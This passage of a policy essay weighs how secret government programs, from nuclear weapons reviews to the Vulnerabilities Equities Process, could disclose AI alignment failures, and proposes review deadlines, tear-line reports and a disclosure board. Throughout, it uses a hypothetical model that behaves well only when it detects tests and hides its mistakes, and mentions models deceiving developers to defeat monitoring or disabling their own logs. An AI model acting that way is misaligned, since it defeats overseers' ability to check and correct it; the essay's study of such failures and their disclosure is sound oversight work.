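But the panel warned that nobody could confirm such odds for every possible accident. It wanted officials to demand proof that a weapon was safe "rather than being satisfied with lack of evidence that it is unsafe". It also recommended "red teams" to challenge each design, which could report directly to the secretaries of defense and energy if the designers disagreed.

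It is hard to tell how much effect the panel had. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the SRAM-A off the alert bombers in June, before the panel reported but after the danger had become public. Later in the decade, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy organization, said that the panel's concerns had mostly been resolved, in large part because the United States had retired older weapons. The end of the Cold War would probably have brought many of those retirements anyway. The Navy kept the Trident II warhead in service.

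Congress also heard from Ray Kidder, a weapons physicist at Livermore. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and other supporters of a nuclear test ban had asked him what the safety problems meant for such a ban. Von Hippel found little disagreement between Kidder and the panel about the existing problems, but they differed on the remedy. The panel wanted the laboratories to explore radically new designs, such as a warhead that keeps its plutonium apart from the explosive until shortly before use. Kidder doubted that this was worth the very large number of nuclear tests it would require.

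The second review, Kidder's, also told the public more. In its public version, the panel only hinted that some warheads might produce a nuclear explosion if their explosive went off at a single point. Kidder publicly indicated that the problem was with artillery shells. In July 1991 Kidder also graded the safety of the stockpile in a public report, which the journal article *Nuclear warhead safety* (1991) excerpted. Readers still could not check the calculations, but they could compare two accounts by people who had seen secret information and whose sponsors wanted different things.

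### A proposal for AI benchmarks

On October 9, 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed outside assessors for the classified hacking benchmarks under Executive Order 14409. It objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. The agency's role may also be growing. In August, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part in the government's tests (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

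Under the proposal, the Pentagon would appoint federally funded research and development centers, which contractors run for government agencies, to assess the benchmarking. Cleared officials would still make the final decisions. The proposal names four centers that already have secure buildings and suitable staff: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

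The proposal argues that the centers have no stake in the result because their agreements with the government restrict outside work and they do not rely on money from AI developers. This is mostly convincing with respect to companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes AI safety claims for currently resting on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose, and the centers would be more independent than either. They do have some ties to the industry, though. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways To Evaluate Large Language Models* announced a joint paper by its institute and OpenAI on how to test models' cybersecurity skills.

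The centers are much less independent of the government. The Defense Department sponsors all four, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026). The NSA itself sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, as the Institute for Defense Analyses' *About IDA* confirms. A center that depends on the NSA could therefore end up with the NSA's benchmark.

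Federal rules require these centers to be objective and free of conflicts of interest. But the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021) explains that they must also disclose their activities fully to their sponsor, which reviews their contracts at least every five years before renewing them. The Defense Department approves all work by its centers in advance. Employees of the Institute for Defense Analyses need a clearance to keep their jobs, according to its page *What Are FFRDCs?* A center can still do honest work under these conditions, and it might well tell the NSA privately that its benchmark was bad, but telling the public would be riskier.

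The Drell panel criticized a similar arrangement. Most members of two existing safety groups reported to the military service that would use the weapon, so raising a problem might hurt a member's career. The panel wanted Los Alamos and Livermore to lead the reviews of each other's designs. For AI, the Pentagon could at least exclude the NSA's own center. An Energy Department laboratory would be better still, if it could report directly to Congress.

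Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the June order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the GAO no role. Congress could still appoint its own panel, as it did in 1990, but it would need the agencies to cooperate.

Even fully independent assessors of these benchmarks would look only at hacking, so they could miss an alignment failure, just as the Skipjack reviewers could approve the cipher and miss the flaw in the LEAF.

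### What a panel on alignment could certify

In the imagined program, a cleared panel could confirm that the failure was real. Its members could choose their own tasks, remove the signs of supervision and see whether the model hid its mistakes. They could read the training records and judge whether the staff had good reason to blame that step. They could compare the public warning with the classified report and say whether officials had left out anything that other developers needed. If the company suspected that officials had invented the danger to slow it down, the panel's confirmation would be strong evidence that they had not, especially if the government had not chosen every member.

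The panel could not certify that a repaired model was safe. Skipjack worked the same way whether or not anyone was studying it, but this model changes its behavior when it detects a test. Even with a model that could not detect tests, the panel would need an enormous number of them to show that failures were very rare. If a model fails in a fraction $p$ of cases, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests in a row is

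$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If a system fails independently with probability $p$ on each test, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in a million, the panel would need about three million tests with no failures. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those in the tests. The panel could honestly report how many tests it ran, who wrote them and what it did not examine.

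Speed would also be a problem. The Skipjack report came out about 15 weeks after the president announced the plan, and the reviewers did not meet until the tenth week. The company in the example will finish its model before then. A standing panel of people who already had clearances could start within days, though after a few years they might think much like the program's staff.

Readers could not reproduce the panel's results, because the model, its training data and its transcripts would stay secret. If outside researchers tried the same training step on another model and saw much less cheating, they would not know whether the panel had made a mistake or the two models were different.

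Blaze could find and publish the flaw in the LEAF because the NSA had provided a working device and permission to publish. A government might be unwilling to hand over a secret AI model in the same way, since anyone who used it could learn its capabilities. But if the program's staff reproduced the failure in an open model, the panel could compare the two models and say publicly whether the same training step had caused the same behavior in both. Outside researchers would then have to trust the panel only about the comparison.

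## Review of papers written by program staff

A cleared panel can vouch for a finding, but for others to check it, the program's staff would have to write a paper and get permission to publish it. A manuscript by a current or former insider must first pass prepublication review, which checks it for secrets. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories have long done such reviews, so their procedure is a reasonable guess at what a secret AI program would use.

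### A manuscript at Los Alamos

Suppose a scientist in the imagined program writes a journal article about the model that behaves well only during safety tests. Under the rules at Los Alamos, the scientist would first take the draft to a derivative classifier, a colleague trained to compare documents with the classification guides. Sinkula (2018) writes in *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* that these classifiers are almost always senior employees with expertise in a relevant field of science or engineering. They must pass a test, retake it every two years and review only documents in their own subjects.

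The classifier considers how people could use the information, what a reader could infer from it, and whether it would reveal a secret when combined with unclassified facts. An author can't spread a secret over several papers, because the rules forbid dividing classified information into pieces that are each unclassified. Classifiers can't assign a secrecy level to information that no classification guide covers, so a paper about a newly discovered failure would probably have to go to someone with more authority.

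One classifier's approval is enough for a page on the laboratory's internal network. But if a document comes from a classified subject area and is meant for the public, the laboratory's Classification Office must review it too. The main exception is for papers in a "Designated Unclassified Subject Area", a field that officials have already judged safe. The review can end in several ways:

- **Release.** The paper gets a public report number beginning with LA-UR, and the author can send it to the journal. Sinkula's handbook, for example, is LA-UR-18-21417. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *What are LA-URs?*, staff also check these papers for sensitive information that is not classified.
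- **Editing.** The author removes the secret parts. Collins (1996), in *Public Releasability of Technical Information*, explains that the laboratory reissued some classified reports without their secret passages and added "-Del." to the report numbers.
- **Restriction.** The paper is unclassified, but the public still can't have it, for example because of export controls.
- **Refusal.** The paper stays classified.

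Restrictions on unclassified papers can be hard to remove. Collins, who worked on the laboratory's report collection, found old reports stamped "Limited access" or "Special distribution" with no reason or end date. To remove the restriction, someone had to find the author or ask the Classification Office to review the report without knowing why it was restricted.

An author who disagrees with a decision can discuss it with the classifier and then appeal to the Classification Office. The next step is a written challenge, which goes through two more officials to the Energy Department's own Office of Classification, though an employee may write to that office directly. The handbook forbids retribution against anyone who challenges a decision.

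It is hard to tell how well this works. Neither Sinkula's handbook nor Gibson and Lunn's description of the office, *Protecting knowledge* (2026), gives the number of manuscripts reviewed, the usual wait or the share refused. Some evidence suggests that the office has been short of staff. According to Del Mauro's *Protecting the enterprise* (2023), a veteran analyst named Diana Hollis warned the laboratory's leaders in 2019 that it was losing classification experts faster than it could replace them. They put her in charge, and she hired a new team. A secret AI program might have a worse shortage, because anyone who could tell a harmless detail from a capability secret would also be useful as a researcher.

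Reviewers also miss classified information. ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 19 No. 4* describes a draft inspector general's report about a Los Alamos article. Reviewers cleared the article twice before anyone realized it was classified. The classification officer had not issued the guidance that would have told them. In another case, an employee gave a talk at a large public event, and an analyst decided two months later that the talk should have been classified.

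### Snepp v. United States

The duty to submit a manuscript continues after the author leaves the government. Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and promised in writing not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. He later published *Decent Interval*, a book about CIA activities in South Vietnam, without submitting it. The government sued, but conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

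In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Snepp, a former CIA agent. The majority held that he had breached the agency's trust by publishing his book without letting it check for secrets, whether or not the book contained any. The justices reasoned that a former agent might reveal something harmful without realizing it, because the agency knows more about what could expose its sources. They awarded the government all his profits from the book and left in place an order to submit his future writing for review. He had already received about $60,000 when the government sued.

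Three justices dissented. They argued that the agreement existed to protect secrets, that Snepp had revealed none, and that no law authorized the government to take his profits.

Losing the profits would hardly deter the scientist in the imagined program, since journal articles don't usually earn any. But a court could order the scientist to submit all future writing for review, and the program could withdraw the scientist's clearance. If the article did contain a secret, publishing it could also be a crime.

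### Edgar v. Haines

Five former officials challenged the whole review system in April 2019 by suing the CIA, the Pentagon, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies. They argued that the rules on what to submit were too vague, that reviewers had too much discretion, and that the agencies had no binding deadlines.

The agencies do have targets. The NSA aims to finish in 25 days, and the Pentagon asks for articles at least 10 working days before publication. Four of the five had submitted books, which took much longer than the targets in the agencies' current rules:

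| Author | First agency | Current target for a book | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timothy Edgar | ODNI | 30 days, if resources allow | About 3 months |
| Richard Immerman | ODNI | 30 days, if resources allow | About 6 months |
| Melvin Goodman | CIA | 30 days, or more for long or complex works | 11 months |
| Mark Fallon | Pentagon | 30 working days | About 7 months |

Part of the delay comes from referrals. ODNI sent Edgar's book to the CIA and the NSA, and a paper from a secret AI program might need approval from every agency that used the system. A journal article would probably take less time to review than a book, but the company in the example could finish its model even during a fairly quick one.

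In June 2021, a federal appeals court ruled for the government in *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines*. Judge Niemeyer (2021) compared the system to a funnel, in which authors must submit a broad range of material so that reviewers can find the small part that is secret. The former officials had complained about phrases such as "subjects of significant concern" in the Pentagon's rules, but the court thought people who had worked in national security would generally know what to submit.

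Niemeyer acknowledged that a long delay could leave an article of interest only to historians. But he reasoned that the agencies had target times for finishing reviews, and that a few slow book reviews did not make the whole system unconstitutional. The court did not decide whether those reviews had taken too long, so an author could still sue over a slow review. A lawsuit would probably be too slow to help with an urgent warning, since this case took more than two years to reach the appeals court's decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022, according to *Edgar v. Haines*, a page by the Knight Institute, one of the groups that brought the suit.

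The court also allowed agencies to remove public information that is still classified, because a former official who repeats it may seem to confirm it. If a university group published a paper blaming the same training step for the failure, a scientist who had left the imagined program could not safely write that the group was right, even though that confirmation might be what convinced other developers.

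### Why reviewers withhold too much

A reviewer at Los Alamos can formally be penalized for intentionally or negligently classifying a document too high, such as marking it Secret when it should be Confidential, as well as too low. Sinkula adds that reviewers rarely receive a security infraction for an honest mistake.

A reviewer risks much more by approving a paper that reveals a secret than by withholding a paper that doesn't. If a secret gets out, investigators can find the document and the name of the person who approved it, but the author is the only person likely to complain about a withheld paper.

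An invented calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability $p$ that a paper contains a damaging secret. Release would do harm $H$ if it does and good $B$ if it doesn't, so the reviewer should release the paper when

$$pH < (1-p)B, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If the harm would be 10 times the good, the reviewer should release any paper with less than about a 9% chance of containing such a secret. But if the reviewer personally expects to lose 100 times as much from a leak as from needless secrecy, the limit falls to about 1%. The reviewer would then withhold every paper with a 1% to 9% chance, even though releasing them would do more good than harm on average.

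The *Edgar* case contains some evidence that reviewers cut too much. Immerman appealed the cuts to his history of the CIA and eventually published about 80% of what the agencies had removed. The ACLU's *Edgar v. Haines* reports that Fallon's book on torture came back with 113 redactions, many of which covered information on the public record. Goodman believed the CIA made all its changes to his book to spare itself embarrassment.

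These are allegations by people who were suing the government, and the courts dismissed the case without testing them. Immerman's result is the strongest evidence, because the agencies agreed to restore the text. It also shows that an appeal can work if the author persists. Edgar did not challenge the cuts to his book, because he wanted to publish on time and stay on good terms with the reviewers.

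The government's main reply is that authors lack the information to judge what is safe to publish. A detail that looks harmless to its author may fill a gap in what a foreign intelligence service already knows, and the reviewer may be unable to explain this without revealing more. This is sometimes true, but it would justify almost any cut. The Department of Energy's own 1997 classification review called for a stricter standard, under which officials could classify information only for "explainable judgments of identifiable risk to national security". A reviewer who had to give such an explanation, at least to a cleared colleague, would find it harder to cut a passage just to be safe.

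### The dispute over academic cryptography

Review can also extend to people who have never worked for the government or promised it anything. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the ideas behind modern public cryptography. They had not seen any classified material, but the NSA regarded their technique as classified, according to an internal history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014).

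In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a conference that included more of it. Meyer warned that publishing research on encryption might break arms export laws. He gave only his home address, but reporters discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

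Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which subjects to avoid, but its staff would not tell him. He now consulted Stanford's lawyer, who thought publication was legal but warned that the university couldn't pay his fine or go to jail for him. Two of his students had planned to present papers in October. After talking to their families, they stood on the stage while Hellman, who had tenure, presented for them. The government took no action.

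The same month, the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by one of its professors, George Davida. About six months later, the patent office ordered Davida to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Wallerstein (1982) notes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the order gave no reason, no end date and no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

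At least one of these orders seems to have been unnecessary even by the NSA's standards. A reader's comment under Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, quotes an NSA history of the scrambler case, according to which neither the agency's research directorate nor the one responsible for protecting communications thought the invention should be classified.

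The NSA also tried to influence research through grants. In 1980 it told the National Science Foundation that publishing the likely results of two proposals, by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, would seriously harm national security. It suggested that the two men contact the NSA about funding instead. Adleman feared that his work would end up classified. The foundation funded him itself, but required him to submit any results that might need classification for its review and wait up to 60 days before publishing them. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to the same condition and negotiated different wording.

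### The voluntary review plan

Inman first sought a law restricting cryptographic research, similar to the Atomic Energy Act, but it had no chance in Congress. In 1980 the American Council on Education formed a study group that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members, who had no clearances for the work, could not judge how much secrecy was necessary.

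It recommended a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal, and the NSA would quickly return it with any requests for changes and, as far as possible, the reasons. If the author disagreed, a committee of five could advise. The NSA's director would choose two of the committee's members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three. Authors and journals could ignore the requests.

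Davida, a member of the group, voted against the plan. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge usable in real systems, and that voluntary review might lead to compulsory review. He had some reason to fear compulsory review. Inman had moved to the CIA by early 1982, and The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography* (1982) reported that Inman had twice warned scientists that the government might impose restraint if they did not practice it themselves.

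The trial went better than Davida had feared. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and everyone involved agreed on how to resolve them. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found that the agency had asked for only a few changes since the trial began, with no apparent long-term chilling effect on research. The council thought the arrangement was still in effect in 1996, but Inman recalled that it broke down after about a decade as uses for cryptography multiplied. It did not prevent the spread of strong encryption, and the NSA had worried from the start that a major breakthrough would get past review.

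Inman later changed his mind about the danger. Foreign governments adopted the new methods more slowly than he had expected, and poor security at American companies turned out to be a serious problem. He said that, given the choice again, he would want to know how quickly the researchers could make their systems available to protect companies' information as well as the government's.

### Voluntary review of alignment research

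A government with a secret AI program might ask university researchers to submit alignment papers in the same way. Wallerstein gave three reasons why the cryptography plan might not suit other fields. Only a few dozen people worked on cryptography, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood cryptography because it used it every day. Papers that interfered with the agency's work were rare.

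The first of these is clearly untrue of AI safety, which has many more researchers. If a field produced 5,000 papers a year and reviewers objected to the same share as in the cryptography trial, about 220 authors a year would have to negotiate with the government. Many AI researchers also post papers online as soon as they finish them, so officials could not use the wait for a journal's decision to read them first.

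The second condition would hold only if the program's own staff did the reviewing, since they would know best which results overlapped with its secrets. They might then recognize that a university group was investigating the wrong cause of a failure but be unable to say so.

Requests for changes could also reveal what the program wanted to hide. If a reviewer asked a university group to remove one sentence about the training step in the example, the group would probably guess that the step was important, and outside researchers might find that more useful than anything else the plan produced. A reviewer who understood this might make no request about the most important secrets, which would leave them the least protected.

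The third condition may well hold for alignment, because a rival usually learns little from a description of a failure. But if few papers need changes, delaying the rest becomes harder to justify.

Review could extend to universities through former employees even without such a plan. The review agreements at the CIA and ODNI have no end date. If the AI program used similar ones, a scientist who spent two years there and then became a professor would have to submit papers on related subjects for review indefinitely, and co-authors who had never held a clearance would have to wait for the review too.

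### Effects on hiring

Publication limits would probably make it harder for a secret program to hire good alignment researchers, who often build their careers on published work and want other developers to use it. The evidence is indirect. Adleman did not want NSA money because of what it might do to his research. Edgar said review had dissuaded him from writing some pieces, and Fallon had turned down invitations to write articles. But Edgar and Fallon had already left government, so their experience doesn't show how many people refuse to join.

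The weapons laboratories recruit scientists despite the same problem. Los Alamos papers carry a standard notice that the laboratory "strongly supports academic freedom and a researcher's right to publish", and staff who work in its designated unclassified subjects can publish with less review. An AI program could similarly reduce review for experiments on open models. It could also pay outsiders to do unclassified work, as the NSA began doing with a small grants program in fiscal year 1982.

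Some good researchers would join anyway, for the pay, the computing power or the chance to work on the most advanced system. The people who cared most about publishing would be the most likely to stay away or leave. Those who remained might be less likely to notice that a finding mattered outside the program, or to spend months appealing when a reviewer refused to release it.

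## Publication terms for a state AI program

A government that had trouble hiring alignment researchers might accept publication terms to attract them. Advocates would have the best chance of winning such terms before a program began, while officials still needed companies and scientists to join. Once the staff held clearances and the classification guide was in force, advocates would have much less to bargain with.

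### What AI governance writers have proposed

Writers on state-run AI have mostly asked whether a government should build it and who would control it. The best-known case for secrecy is *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected the US government to take charge of the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028 and to move a few hundred core researchers into a secure facility. He wanted tight protection for trained models and for "algorithmic secrets", the methods that make training more efficient. Part of his reasoning was that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to work on alignment at the most dangerous moment, which a country in a close race could not do.

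This is a good reason to hide the methods that produce the lead, but a weaker reason to hide a warning about a failure.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left OpenAI, argued the opposite in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He had once thought that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. He came to believe they would race as hard as they could anyway, and that China would find out what was happening even if the American public did not. If so, secrecy would mainly exclude the outside scientists who could help with alignment.

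Some alignment researchers have voluntarily kept their work secret. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it specifically decided to release them, partly because work on understanding AI might also help people build it. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) favored openness about safety techniques but found that openness about capabilities could make an AI race worse.

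Who could use a published finding depends on how the government organizes the work. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought concluded in 2024 that merging Western projects to build human-level AI into one would probably do more harm than good, chiefly because it would concentrate power. A merger would also leave hardly anyone outside the project with a model advanced enough to reproduce its findings. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke expected the government to control companies through rules, contracts and security requirements instead of taking them over. In that case, advocates could seek publication terms in each company's contract.

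The secrecy of 2026 has prompted more specific proposals, though they concern tests of commercial models. The Cato Institute (2026), which favors limited government, accepted that officials should classify details that would help with a cyberattack, but wanted them to classify selectively. It argued that wholesale secrecy invites suspicion of cronyism whether the government approves a model or blocks it. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, an article in Tech Policy Press, proposed a network of independent institutes that would test models and publish their methods and results. Neither proposal would release anything from a classified program, whose models the institutes would never see.

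### Publication rules in the bills before Congress

Congress could make publication terms binding. As of early December 2026, it had three major proposals on frontier AI before it, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. These evaluators would often be the first people outside a company to learn of a failure.

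*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "increased transparency from frontier labs" but does not mention what evaluators could publish. Hashim and colleagues do not mention a publication rule either. The bill's sponsors had invited comments before releasing a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service, so advocates could still ask for a clear rule. The other two proposals, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, would rely on independent verification organizations instead of government testers.

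The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier to report on catastrophic risks at least every six months. The developer would publish each report within 30 days. It could black out trade secrets, its methods of preventing risks, and anything that might harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it would have to describe and justify the cuts. If the U.S. attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought a cut was too broad, a Commerce Department official would have 30 days to review it. Outside researchers could not ask for that review.

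These duties would probably not apply to a state program. They cover entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and the definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". A company that supplied a model confidentially for national security reasons could also postpone its public report until it deployed the model without those restrictions, which might never happen for a model built only for classified networks.

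The bill covers the kind of failure in the imagined program. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" includes a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. A private developer would have 72 hours to report the incident confidentially to the Commerce Department, but the incident rules do not require the department to warn other developers. Starting in 2028, the department would send Congress and the president an annual report with only anonymized, combined information about such incidents. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Congress would also receive every emergency order that suspended or restricted a model, so legislators might learn about the worst cases sooner.

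The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 comes closer to planning for a state program. Its entry in AGORA (2025), a database of AI laws, describes a program of standardized and classified testing in the Energy Department. The copy of the bill on congress.wiki also directs the program to develop options for government control of superhuman AI, "including potential nationalization". Congress could reasonably require any such option to include publication terms. It could add a similar requirement to bill text that the House Science Committee (2026) posted in June, which would establish a government AI testing center by statute.

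Advocates have so far focused on AI companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders on September 16 to ask for binding safety standards and for independent, transparent evaluations of advanced models, but they did not ask the government to publish its own findings.

### Safety topics presumed unclassified

A program could begin with a list of safety topics that officials presume to be unclassified. The Energy Department's nuclear regulations (10 CFR Part 1045) offer a model. Topics presumed unclassified under these rules have included basic science, the use of certain safety features, the types of waste that weapons production creates, and the date, place and approximate size of US nuclear tests. The government can therefore disclose that it tested a bomb, and roughly how powerful the bomb was, without describing its design.

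A similar list for AI might include:

- the existence of a type of failure, and the conditions in which it appears;
- tests that expose the failure;
- causes that lie in training methods already described in public;
- fixes that did not work;
- experiments on models that anyone can download.

Failed fixes belong on the list because other developers may be relying on them. The size of the program's models, their data and computing power, and any new training methods would stay secret by default. These terms follow the division of a finding into failure, test, fix, evidence and scale, except that they separate public training methods from new ones.

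The officials who write classification guides would apply the list, and the Information Security Oversight Office could check the guides against it. A published regulation would be harder to change quietly than an internal guide, but courts seldom order the release of information that officials consider secret.

Officials could evade the list by departing from its presumptions. Under the nuclear regulations, a presumption is only the starting point for an argument about new information, and an official may depart from it with a reason. A program could also describe every alignment failure as a weakness in a military system, which Executive Order 13526 allows it to classify. The AI list should therefore cover alignment failures wherever staff find them, but let officials withhold the details of a particular military system until its operators have repaired it.

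A standard clause in Pentagon contracts forbids contractors to release even unclassified information about their work without approval, which they must request at least 10 business days in advance. The clause has an exception for fundamental research. Contractors would also need a similar exception for listed safety topics, because otherwise a contracting officer could block a paper that the classification office had cleared.

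### A deadline for decisions

The government already has deadlines for disputes over secrecy, but they are far too long for an urgent warning. An agency is supposed to answer a formal challenge to a classification decision within 60 days. After 120 days without an answer, the challenger may go to the interagency appeals panel, which has a large backlog.

A better rule would set different review deadlines for different documents. A reviewer might have five working days for a one-page warning, 30 for a description of a test, and 90 for a full paper. The five-day deadline is realistic only if the warning is short and stays within the list of safety topics.

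What happens when reviewers miss a deadline matters as much as how long the deadline is. Automatic release would make reviewers take the deadline seriously, but an unsure reviewer could refuse everything on the last day. A government would also hesitate to release a full technical paper because a reviewer was on leave. It might accept automatic release for one-page warnings and send overdue papers to a disclosure board, along with the name of the official who had not decided.

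An agency's inspector general could enforce the deadlines by comparing the dates of internal reports with the dates of decisions. Managers would probably try to delay the start of the deadline period, for example by asking for more experiments before accepting that the staff had a finding. To prevent this, the period should start when anyone first reports a failure to a supervisor in writing. Early reports will sometimes be wrong, so the warning should state how confident the staff are.

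### Separate safety reports

Intelligence agencies often write secret reports with a "tear line". The text below the line gives the substance of the report without revealing its sources or methods, so more people may read it. Executive Order 13526 likewise directs officials to put classified information in a separate addendum, where practicable, if it makes up only a small part of a document. Advocates could ask an AI program to write up every significant alignment failure this way.

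Authors should write the public version first. If they start from a Secret report, they have to justify every sentence they want to keep, and the gaps may show readers what is missing. Starting from the warning lets them include only what another developer needs to know and put the rest in the addendum.

The program's director could refuse to accept a classified failure report without a public version attached. That rule would be easy to enforce, but a team could easily satisfy it with a statement too vague to help other developers, such as "The model showed unexpected behavior during testing." A useful public version would have to explain what the model did, when it did so, how another developer could look for the same behavior, and what remained uncertain. A cleared panel could check a sample of the public versions against the classified ones each year.

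Staff could still move embarrassing results into the addendum. The program might also avoid the requirement by deciding that a failure was not significant, so the definition of "significant" should depend on what the model did, not how worried managers were. For example, a model turning off its own logs would always count as a significant failure.

### A disclosure board

A reviewer who looks only for secrets has no reason to consider the harm to people who never receive a warning. A board could weigh that harm against the harm of revealing secrets. The US government has used a similar process for software flaws, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), since about 2010. When an agency finds a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, officials use the VEP to decide whether to keep it secret for spying on foreign computers or tell the maker so that everyone can fix it.

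The current rules are in a charter that the White House published in November 2017. The process works like this:

1. The agency submits the flaw to a secretariat at the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose or withhold it.
2. Within one business day, the secretariat notifies the other agencies.
3. Agencies with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
4. If any object, they have seven business days to try to settle the disagreement.
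5. An unresolved case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, or sooner if necessary. It decides by majority vote if it can't reach consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
6. After a decision to disclose, the agency informs the software's maker within seven business days if possible. The board reconsiders withheld flaws every year.

The board has members from 10 departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury and Energy as well as the CIA and the Pentagon. It considers four groups of questions. The first group covers defensive questions, such as how many people use the product, how badly an attacker could hurt them, and whether somebody else is likely to find the flaw. The others cover the flaw's value for intelligence, military and police work; the effect on the government's relations with companies; and the effect on its relations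 with allies.

A contested case can take about eight weeks even without an appeal, which would be too late for the company in the example. The steps before the board meets take up to 13 business days, the wait for a monthly meeting can add four weeks, and disclosure takes up to seven more business days.

The NSA reported in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say whether it had used them first. The rest included flaws that companies fixed before the agency told them and flaws it withheld for national security. The percentage also counts trivial and dangerous flaws equally. An AI program could release 91 minor findings, withhold the nine that mattered most, and report the same rate. Congress later required annual figures, and the first public count showed that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, ten of which had first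 gone through the process in earlier years. The report did not include the number still secret.

Some flaws never reach the board. The charter exempts cases covered by agreements with partners or by sensitive operations, and the annex describing these exemptions is classified. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. It did not submit the method for review, because it had not bought the technical details and said it knew too little about the flaw. An AI program that used a company's model could avoid review in the same way, by leaving the details of a failure with the company under a confidentiality agreement.

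The best-known failure involved EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The Washington Post reported that the agency had used it for more than five years. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw after learning that the tool had been stolen, and Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. In May, attackers whom the US government later linked to North Korea used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked files on more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Many of the victims had not installed the fix. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in an attack called NotPetya, which cost businesses worldwide an estimated $10 billion.

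EternalBlue shows that a government can lose control of a flaw it has withheld, and that a warning only weeks before the danger may not protect everyone. That isn't enough to conclude that every flaw should be disclosed immediately. Former officials told the Post that the tool had produced extraordinarily valuable intelligence, and a board that weighed the risk honestly might still have voted to keep it.

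That risk depends largely on whether other people find the flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart estimated in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) that outsiders find about 5.7% of a collection of secret flaws in a year. At a constant rate, the chance that somebody finds a particular flaw within five years is

$$1-(1-0.057)^5 \approx 0.25$$

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the annual figure at 15% to 20% in *Taking Stock* (2017). At 15%, the five-year chance rises to about 56%.

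For most alignment failures, a disclosure board would have to apply this criterion in reverse. A software flaw usually does harm only after an attacker finds it, so it is safer to withhold one that nobody else is likely to discover. But a model that behaves well only during tests can do harm without an attacker, so other developers need the warning more if they are unlikely to discover the failure themselves. The software rule still makes sense for a failure that an enemy could trigger deliberately.

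An AI board would also need different people from the software board. The NSA runs the secretariat of the board that reviews software flaws, and it has a strong interest in what that board decides. For AI, the secretariat should be outside the program, and the members should include cleared alignment researchers and someone responsible for the safety of civilian AI. The board should be able to meet within days. The president could create it by order, as happened with the software board, but a later president could abolish it as easily. Congress could protect it better by statute and could require the annual report to count withheld findings by severity.

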